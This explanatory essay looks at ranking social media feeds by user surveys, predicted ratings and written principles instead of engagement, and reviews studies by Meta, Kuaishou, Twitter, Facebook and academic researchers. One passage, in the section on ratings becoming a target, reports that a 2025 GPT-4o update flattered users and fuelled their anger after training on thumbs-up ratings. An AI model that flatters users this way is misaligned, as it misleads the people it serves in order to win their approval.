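All of these options could be criticized as paternalistic, meaning they override people's choices for their own good. Someone who clicks on celebrity gossip every evening hasn't asked a company to improve their family life. Surge AI wonders what YouTube would be like if it aimed to make people smile, even if they spent less time there, but someone who would rather watch a grim documentary might reasonably object.

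Defenders of the method can reply that somebody also chose the click objective for users. Twitter's staff decided, without a vote by users, that a reply was worth 27 likes. Chronological order isn't neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often.

This reply shows that every ranking involves value judgements, but some let users decide more than others. An engagement ranking at least responds to what each person does. When people rate their own feeds against a company's principle, the company chooses the principle, but they judge which posts meet it. The company controls both steps when trained raters apply 50 pages of its guidelines. The charge of paternalism is therefore much stronger against the trained raters Chen prefers than against the panel in the 2022 trial. It is weaker still if people can switch to a different principle or turn the ranking off.

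A platform could also publish its principle and rating scale, as Google does for search. People could then argue about whether the principle is good, and independent researchers could recruit their own raters to check whether the feed follows it.

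## How can a few thousand ratings rank billions of posts?

Paying to have every post rated once wouldn't be enough, because two readers can honestly disagree about the same post. Platforms that use ratings therefore treat them much as they treat clicks. They collect some, then train a model to predict how each reader would rate each post, including posts that no one has rated.

The main difficulty is that ratings are scarce. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and people answer fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). A billion views therefore produce fewer than 100,000 answers.

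### From answers to predictions

Training on ratings takes four steps:

1. Ask a random sample of people about posts they have just seen.
2. Give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom answer.
3. Fit a model that predicts the answers from what the platform knows about the person and the post.
4. Run the model on every candidate post and add its prediction to the ranking score.

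The sampling in step 1 limits what the model can learn. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, so it can't cover videos that people abandon at once, as they often do with crude clickbait. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Retentive Relevance* that a team at Meta instead asked about randomly chosen videos, including ones that people had skipped.

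Step 2 deals with response bias. In the previous section's example, 10% of the 600 contented users answered but only 2% of the 400 annoyed ones, so the survey average was about 3.7 when the true average was 3.1. To correct this, the platform multiplies each answer by a weight:

w = 1 ÷ (probability that this kind of person answers)

Each answer from a contented person now counts 10 times and each from an annoyed person 50 times, so 60 answers represent 600 people and eight answers represent 400. The weighted average is 3.1, which is correct. However, the weighting adds noise, because eight people now determine 40% of the result. The 68 answers are only about as informative as 38 equally weighted ones.

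The platform also has to know the probabilities, but it has no record of who is annoyed. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated the probabilities from people's age, region, activity and time on the platform. If satisfied and annoyed people look alike in those records, the bias remains.

For a yes-or-no question, the model in step 3 can use the same log loss as a model that predicts clicks, multiplied by the weight:

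loss = −w × [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and r is the predicted probability of a yes. Companies often convert answers on a five-point scale to this form. Bakhshi and colleagues counted the top two answers as yes and the bottom two as no. They dropped the neutral answers, which had made the model worse at telling the two groups apart.

If raters compare two posts side by side, neither post has a yes or no of its own. The model then gives each post a score r, which can be any number, and a function called the sigmoid turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

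P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

loss = −w × log P(the rater's choice beats the other post)

If posts A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if A leads by 2. If A leads by 1 and w is 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together. The probabilities and the loss depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. The platform therefore has to put the scores on a fixed scale before combining them with anything else.

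Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a single video. It then pairs a video that got a better answer with one that got a worse answer, and trains on these pairs with the side-by-side loss, without the weights.

A few thousand survey answers are far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch. For Reels, Facebook's short videos, Meta trained a small extra layer that takes the main model's predictions as input. The main model has already learned from a huge number of reactions to predict how likely someone is to like, share or keep watching a video. The extra layer only has to learn how those predictions relate to survey answers. For example, it might learn that videos with a high predicted chance of a click but a short predicted viewing time tend to get low ratings.

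A layer with only these inputs couldn't tell the accurate medical articles described earlier from the inaccurate ones. Meta also gave its layer information about each video's content, which can help if it reflects that difference.

Kuaishou trains on both answers and behaviour, but it has over 10,000 views for every answer, so the behaviour would otherwise drown out the answers. Li and colleagues gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data can't change. They also added a term to the loss that pushes the main model towards the order the answers imply. In a seven-day live test in two settings, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

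### Blending ratings with engagement

The simplest way to carry out step 4 is a weighted average:

S = (1 − a)E + aR

E is the post's engagement score and R is its predicted rating, both from 0 to 1. The weight a is the share of the final score that comes from ratings. Suppose an informative post has an engagement score of 0.4 and a predicted rating of 0.8, while a clickbait post has an engagement score of 0.6 and a predicted rating of 0.2.

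| Weight on ratings (a) | Informative post | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The informative post goes first once a exceeds 0.25. In general, the order flips at:

a = engagement gap ÷ (engagement gap + rating gap)

In the example, this is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. Real predictions are rarely so far apart, because a model that can't distinguish two posts well will keep both predictions near the average. If it predicted 0.56 for the informative post and 0.44 for the clickbait, the rating gap would shrink from 0.6 to 0.12, and the clickbait would stay on top until a reached 0.625. A company with a weak model therefore has to give its predictions more weight than a company with a strong model would, or accept that they will change the ranking little.

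### Facebook's survey about interests

Meta described its survey model for Reels in January 2026. During randomly chosen sessions, Meta asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. It weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who responded, converts them to yes or no, and trains the extra layer to predict them.

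Meta compared the new model with its previous rule for guessing people's interests. Precision is the share of predicted matches that were real, and recall is the share of real matches that the model found.

| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test matched people's interests. Always answering "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model is clearly better than both, but part of its 12-point gain over the old rule is due to how poor that rule was. Out of 1,000 videos, the survey model would find about 260 of the 393 matches and wrongly label 151 other videos as matches.

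The ranking now gives videos with a high predicted rating what Meta calls a "modest boost" and demotes those with a low one. The model also helps choose candidate videos. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reported more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

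This is good evidence that a company can predict survey answers well enough to change a very large feed, and that doing so doesn't have to reduce engagement. It is weaker evidence that this reduces clickbait, because viewers rated how well a video matched their interests, not whether it met a wider principle such as teaching them something or bringing them closer to a friend. A misleading video about someone's favourite hobby can still match their interests "a lot".

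Higher scores on the question the company trained the model to predict are also weak evidence that people were better off. A different question, such as whether they regretted watching, would be a stronger test. As with YouTube's switch to viewing time, the rise in engagement can't show whether people were better off.

### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta, compared three questions. One was about interests, and another asked whether the video was worth the person's time. The third, a new question, asked how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries.

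The researchers then tested which survey answers helped predict whether someone would return the next day. Predictions based on behavioural and other records alone were right 78.0% of the time. Adding the new question raised this to 83.0%, whereas adding the interest question raised it only to 78.2% and adding "worth your time" left it at 78.0%. A company that chose its survey questions by this test would drop the two that are more directly about the content.

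Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model on the new question and adjusted each video's score according to the predicted probability r of a "likely to return" answer:

| Predicted probability | Change to the ranking score |
|---|---|
| Above 0.76 | Add a fixed amount α |
| From 0.38 to 0.76 | None |
| Below 0.38 | Subtract β × (0.38 − r) |

With a made-up β of 0.5, a video with an r of 0.18 would lose 0.1. Videos in the middle band are uncertain cases, so they are neither boosted nor demoted. The team chose the upper limit so that 80% of boosts would go to the right videos, and the lower limit so that 60% of demotions would. About 40% of demotions would therefore hit videos the person would have rated well.

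In a 14-day live test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, "not interested" taps fell by 2.6%, and reported content fell by 1.4%. These changes are small, but all three are improvements.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so an intention to return is a better sign of value than another minute of scrolling. But people also return out of habit or to see how a quarrel ends. Asking users whether they intend to return is essentially asking them to forecast the company's success, and a post can score well without meeting any principle about what the product is for.

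### What platforms say about their surveys

Most of what companies know about surveys is private. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents some of it, collected at a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found such use "far from pervasive". The platforms at the workshop may have been unusually interested in the subject.

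One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, then of two posts, the one with the higher prediction would get the better answer only 56% of the time. Such a model can still improve a feed, because the recommender chooses from many candidates. The tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get answers that average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than 64% of all answers.

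The same model could also work better for posts about cats than for posts about politics, so a company may need to collect extra answers on the subjects where its model is weakest.

Small changes in wording changed people's answers, such as asking whether a post made them angry rather than whether it would make other people angry. Most answers on five-point scales were a 4 or a 5, partly because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering four kinds of praise, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one criticism.

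This sensitivity lets companies choose the answer they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can search for an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The public would then hear that users had disapproved of a post, even though the company had chosen the question to fit its own view of which posts were bad.

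Survey predictions have nonetheless had useful effects. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was linked to people staying on the platform longer, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

The evidence is better for quality scores, which are the same for every reader and often come from paid raters or models trained on their labels. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The scores for clickbait and pages stuffed with ads made the biggest difference. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

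YouTube saw a similar delay after it demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues say that a typical launch test lasts one or two weeks. The results of such a test would have counted against reducing clickbait at either company.

### Learning from "See less often"

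Platforms can also get stated preferences from buttons such as "not interested". Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. Some people also report or block posts to push down opponents. The remaining taps are rare but show fairly clearly what people want, and Twitter tested a way to use them to interpret users' other behavior.

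Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, studied notifications that recommended tweets. They treated value as a hidden yes or no, and assumed that nobody taps "See less often" on a tweet they value. The share of people who tap it after some other action then indicates how many didn't value the tweet:

share who did not value it = tap rate after the action ÷ tap rate among people who did not value it

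Suppose that, among people who open a tweet and don't value it, 4% tap the button. If 1.4% of everyone who clicks taps the button, then 35% of those who click (1.4 ÷ 4) didn't value the tweet, and 65% did. If 0.28% of people who reply tap the button, then 93% of those who reply valued the tweet. These tap rates are invented, but the results are close to the real estimates below.

| Action | Estimated chance that the person valued the tweet |
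|---|---|
| Click on the notification | 65% |
| Watch the video | 77% |
| Stay for more than 6 seconds | 80% |
| Click on a link in the tweet | 84% |
| Reply | 93% |
| Stay for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

People often open a tweet to find out what it is before they tap "See less often", so those taps are more common after clicks. When the researchers left this out of the model, the method went badly wrong. It put the value of a click at 32%, below the 50% it started with before using any data on behaviour, so a click counted as a sign of dislike.

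The full version also has weaknesses. To estimate how often dissatisfied people tap the button, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its recommender had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the recommended ones. They warn that people may click more on recommended tweets for reasons other than value, especially if the recommender was built to get clicks.

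The high estimate for replies is hard to reconcile with the confrontation effect. The model counts a person who replies in anger and doesn't tap the button as someone who valued the tweet. Such replies may be rare for notifications, which are often about people the user follows, but they are probably more common in a feed full of strangers' political posts. The researchers didn't check their estimates against a survey or report a test of a feed ranked using those estimates.

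Facebook tested a model that predicted dislikes, trained partly on taps of the X in the corner of a post. According to Cunningham and colleagues, answers that a post was "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

### Language models as raters

A language model can rate a post directly against a written principle if the company gives it the post, the principle and a scale with a description of each score. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do this for the 19 basic values that their audit of X also used, with a short description of each value and a scale from 0 to 6. A company can rate every post this way, or have the language model rate a large sample and train a smaller, cheaper model on those ratings.

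A language model could do the narrower job of reading people's reactions to posts. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger Zvi (2026) suggests that X's Grok could judge whether each reply or quote shows that its writer was glad to have seen the post. The ranking could then penalise posts for angry replies instead of rewarding them. This would address the confrontation effect, but only for people who reply, and the model would have to recognise sarcasm.

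To find out whether such ratings are any good, a company has people and the language model rate the same posts. The plain share of matching answers can mislead. Suppose people label 100 of 1,000 posts as clickbait, the model also labels 100, and they agree on 60 of them. They also agree on 860 posts that neither labels as clickbait, so they match on 92% of posts. But two raters who each labelled 100 posts at random would match on 82%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

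kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The company also needs to know how well people agree with each other, because no model can match everyone when they disagree.

Epstein and colleagues made that comparison with 1,079 people, who rated 5,211 posts from X feeds for the 19 values. A typical post had six raters. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, and an off-the-shelf GPT model's ratings matched theirs even less closely. One post, for example, said that not every disability is visible. All its raters thought it expressed concern for others and none thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

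The researchers then trained a language model on the ratings and adjusted it to each person using a few of their own answers. Its predictions correlated with a person's ratings 66% more strongly than other people's ratings did, and 28% more strongly than the majority view did. For a principle this subjective, a single score per post is therefore a poor substitute for a personal prediction. People should disagree less about narrower questions, such as whether a headline hides what the article is about.

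Language models also repeat their mistakes. If five people each misjudge 20% of posts, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on only about 6%. Asking one model five times won't help if it misreads the post the same way each time. Posters can also test drafts on a similar model until they find wording that scores well.

A model also can't consider information it isn't given, such as the linked article or the fact that the author is the reader's sister. Participants at the 2024 workshop expected language models to make quality ratings cheaper and faster, but they didn't settle how involved people should remain.

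### When the rating becomes the target

A predicted rating is still a proxy, and ranking by it favors posts that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 candidate posts all deserve a rating of 0.5, and the model's estimates are typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 0.82 on average, and the recommender will put that post first even though it is no better than the rest. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

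Random errors like these waste places in the feed but don't favour any kind of post, whereas shared tastes among raters can. People tend to rate agreeable things highly. When Milli, Carroll and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted, most of the tweets it removed were by those people's political opponents.

The clearest example of this problem comes from a chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery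 in check.

Users rated the answers themselves with the thumbs, which is much closer to what Chen proposes than counting clicks. Each rating may have been sincere, but a person who has just heard that their plan is brilliant is poorly placed to judge whether the advice was good. A reader may likewise give top marks to a post whose author says the reader's side is right.

OpenAI had launched the new version after the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it and most other evaluations looked good. None of the launch tests measured flattery specifically, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI promised to block future launches over concerns like these, even when the A/B tests looked good.

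## What happens when feeds are ranked by principles instead?

No platform seems to have published a test of Edwin Chen's full proposal, which replaces engagement altogether with ratings against a written principle. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* simulated a feed ranked by stated preferences, and Meta's survey model for Reels only adjusted an engagement ranking. But Facebook and several groups of researchers have judged posts against a principle and used those judgments to change what real people saw. People usually saw less hostile content. Some used the platform less, and others used it more.

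### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to answer "bad" for the posts that reached the most people, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a *New York Times* article that drew on internal documents.

A team at Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", Facebook's word for visits. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but visits and time spent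 did not fall. Facebook approved the second version.

This test used the method closest to Chen's of any in this section. Users judged posts, a model learned to predict their judgements, and the company changed the ranking for people who were using Facebook normally. But the model could only move posts down, and engagement still decided the rest of the order. The question was also vague, because someone might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world when they meant that the massacre was bad.

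Roose and colleagues don't say how far visits fell, so we can't tell how large a drop Facebook was unwilling to accept. Users may have visited less because they valued the new feed less, or because they had fewer arguments to come back to.

### A week with less hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower principle without X's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some political posts. Each person installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order.

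On the server, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier researchers had identified as threats to democracy. These included hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About one post in ten met this standard before the experiment began.

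The extension changed nothing for the first three days. In one experiment with 727 people, it then spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feeds of about half of them, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91% compared with the control group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts to about half of the feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, which means dislike of people in the other party rather than disagreement with their policies. Participants rated their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The effects didn't differ measurably between Democrats and Republicans.

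Piccardi and colleagues point out that hostility between the US parties took about three years to grow by this amount. This comparison is about the effect's size, but they couldn't tell how long the effect lasted because they surveyed people only once after the experiment, on the following day. The estimate is also imprecise, with plausible values for the first experiment ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

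When asked inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling about 5 points less angry and about 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. When they looked back over the week in the final survey, they reported no significant difference in emotions from people who saw the usual feed.

Other researchers had moved people to chronological feeds without measurable effect on polarisation. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that targeting animosity works better than changing the mix of political views. The size of the change may matter too, because in the audit with AI accounts, the chronological feed had only about a quarter fewer polarising posts than the ranked one, a much smaller cut than 91%.

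The calmer feed may have slightly reduced engagement on X. In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent or rates of liking and reposting. But reports on the final version, published in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, describe a small drop. According to ScienceBlog, people with the calmer feed spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a platform can make its feed calmer without losing engagement.

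In the preprint, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is right, a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones and lose little engagement.

### Feeds ranked by each person's values

In both of these tests, someone other than the user chose the principle. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let each person choose, using the 19 basic values from the audit of values in X's feed. A language model labelled the values in every post in a person's own X feed. Each value had a weight that set how much the ranking promoted or held back posts expressing it.

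The first experiment had 141 participants, whose weights came from a questionnaire about their values. In the second, 250 people adjusted the weights themselves and watched their feed change. They then saw the feed ranked by their chosen values and X's original, both unlabelled, and had to say which was which. People could tell the two apart. The task became harder as they combined more values, but the difficulty eventually levelled off, so even complicated combinations remained recognisable.

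The new order had almost nothing in common with the old one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of posts:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order)

Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. The average over 188 feeds was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% on average for a random shuffle.

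The experiments show that a language model can turn a set of abstract values into a feed that its owner recognises. They don't show whether people would enjoy using that feed, since nobody used it for a week. Someone who turns up "caring" and turns down "pleasure" may find after a few days that they miss funny posts.

### Five rankings, three platforms, six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The organisers invited other researchers to submit designs for a less divisive feed, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two rankings of their own. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The sample was 9,386 Americans who kept the extension for at least a week. Of these, 2,729 were in a control group with unchanged feeds. To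 find them all, the organisers had to contact more than 250,000 people and spend more than $400,000.

The table shows what each ranking did and how it changed survey measures of polarisation and of experiences on the platforms. Changes are in standard deviations, and a negative number on the experience index means worse experiences. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experiences |
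|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, for instance with ones in which a conservative takes a liberal position | −0.020 | −0.064* |
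| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties were likely to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The first two rankings work much like the method in the previous section. Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also helped fund these two arms, had trained models on people's ratings of about 12,000 online comments. The models scored each new post for good qualities and, in the second ranking, for bad ones too. The extension then sorted the posts by score, ignoring the platform's own order. On average, a post moved 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. But the people who rated the comments were not the people who read the feeds, and their ratings didn't depend on who the reader was.

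Stray and colleagues had to drop one of Jigsaw's models before they started because it was supposed to detect nuance but mostly detected long comments. A platform that used this model for ranking would have taught people to write longer comments.

Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on average. On a bell curve, that moves a person from the exact middle to a point where about 51% of people are more polarised. The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends in each party. People in these data felt, on average, about 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the rankings narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees reported by Piccardi and colleagues, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party.

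About half of the fall in polarisation came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. That may be healthy, but it isn't quite what most people imagine when they hear that a feed brought the two sides closer.

The estimates for all five rankings point in the same direction, but they share one control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from five independent comparisons. Stray and colleagues also planned to examine ten main outcomes. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still look significant about 40% of the time. After a strict correction for ten tests, the polarisation result would no longer be significant, but the worsening of people's experiences still would be.

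The experience index asks whether people recently had a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs. Add News was designed to help people tell true headlines from false ones, but it didn't. The rankings also had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

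On this evidence, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did best. It reduced polarisation about as much as "Add News" and had no measurable effect on people's experiences. The ranking that promoted good qualities without demoting bad ones did less well, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Did people use the platforms less?

Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The average participant used these sites on a computer for only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X, so use fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X.

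| Ranking | Facebook (minutes a day) | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Reported average | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |
| Simple average of the five rows | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 |

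The reported averages seem to describe only the first two rankings, because they almost exactly match Stray and colleagues' separate estimate for those two alone. This is probably because the other three rankings started about a month later. The statistical model compares people with controls who have the same start date, and the control group's start dates match those of the first two rankings. A simple average of the five rows gives an increase on X less than half as large as the reported one.

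The increase on X is still interesting because four of the five rankings produced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always keep people longest, so a feed can sometimes become less divisive and more popular at once. But the extension changed all three sites together, so some people may instead have moved to X because Facebook became duller. In the same estimate, total time across the three sites fell by 0.19 minutes, which could be chance. An experiment that changed only X would settle this.

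### A language model that judges for both parties

Diverse Approval deserves a closer look because it combined a written standard, a five-point scale and a language model as the rater. For each political post, GPT-4o-mini estimated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find it, from 1 to 5, and then did the same for an average Democrat. A post qualified only if both scores were at least 3. Its overall score was the lower of the two:

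score = min(Republican score, Democratic score)

A post rated 5 by one party and 2 by the other fails, while a post rated 3 by both passes despite its lower average. Among posts that pass, one rated 4 by both parties scores higher than one rated 5 by one and 3 by the other. Because each side has a veto, a post can't succeed by delighting one side and insulting the other. This addresses a weakness of ranking by stated preferences, which in the simulation mostly removed tweets by people's political opponents. X uses a similar rule for Community Notes, the user-written corrections under posts.

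The system replaced the political posts in a feed with recent ones that qualified, and added more if politics made up less than 15% of the feed. The replacements came from a fixed list of sources, including fairly neutral news outlets, civil society organisations, state governors and members of Congress. Everyone's replacements came from the same pool, whatever their interests.

This arm had no significant effect on polarisation. Plausible effects range from a reduction of 0.046 standard deviations, which would match the best rankings, to an increase of 0.024. This was the only ranking under which people used X less, by about 17%, and it had almost no effect on their use of Facebook or Reddit.

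We don't yet know whether the veto rule is to blame. Nobody systematically checked the language model's scores against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats, so the posts may not have appealed to both. Even if they did, people may have missed the political posts they lost, some of which came from people they had chosen to follow. For example, everybody might give a governor's statement about road repairs a 3, but that doesn't mean it would keep them on X. The researchers could cheaply test these explanations by asking a few hundred people from each party to rate the posts that the system inserted.

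### What changes if the whole feed is new?

A browser extension can only work with what the platform sends it. Piccardi and colleagues and the first two rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reordered posts that an engagement model had already picked. Suppose a recommender has 1,500 candidates, including 300 that the reader would rate highly, and its engagement model sends the browser 50 posts, of which five are among those 300. The extension can put the five at the top. Someone who reads 20 posts will still see 15 of the others, while a recommender trained on ratings could fill all 20 places from the 300. (These numbers are invented.)

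A recommender trained only on ratings could increase or decrease how much people use the feed. It might find better posts than an extension can. It might also fill the feed with worthy posts that people don't feel like reading, whereas the extension's posts have all been selected as ones the person is likely to react to.

Three of the rankings got around this limit by adding outside posts, but they drew them from short lists of sources. Researchers on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed, could choose from everything people posted there. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three complete feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted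 engagement, one was chronological, and one aimed to reduce the influence of extreme users.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, people using it said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the third feed held back people who post a great deal, filtered out toxic posts and promoted constructive dialogue. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady says the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out how much different users were heard. That isn't quite right, because somebody had to decide what counts as toxic and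 constructive. We also can't tell from the combined result which of the three filters helped.

This is the best evidence so far that people can like a feed built around a principle at least as much as one built for engagement. But the engagement feed was the researchers' own imitation, and it was easier to beat than Facebook's or X's, which have had years of A/B testing. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not hold on other platforms.

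None of these experiments could show how people would change what they post, because too few readers saw the new feeds to give anyone a reason to write differently. Brady's participants didn't significantly change their own posting, liking or sharing. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, since calmer posts would then reach more people and more people would write them. A platform could also rank feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Larger benefits are plausible, but some people would learn to write for the classifier instead, for example by asking insincere questions if it rewards curiosity.

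### Would a company adopt such a ranking?

Most large platforms earn their money from advertising, and people who stay longer see more ads. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) add in *Better Feeds* that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, while investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. If an engineer proposes a ranking that people appreciate more but use less, a manager who approves it will therefore miss a target.

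Executives have known about the conflict for years. In a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

A 7% fall in use would be enormous for a platform. Meta's researchers reported a 0.03% rise in visits as a success for their survey about returning. But the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were first attempts, and Facebook could blend one with its engagement scores until the loss became tolerable. It did roughly that with "bad for the world". The danger is that the company keeps giving the principle less weight until use no longer falls, and by then the principle may have very little effect.

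X, by contrast, could make its feed less divisive and sell more ads if use really rises by 11%. It could find out within weeks by running its own A/B test.

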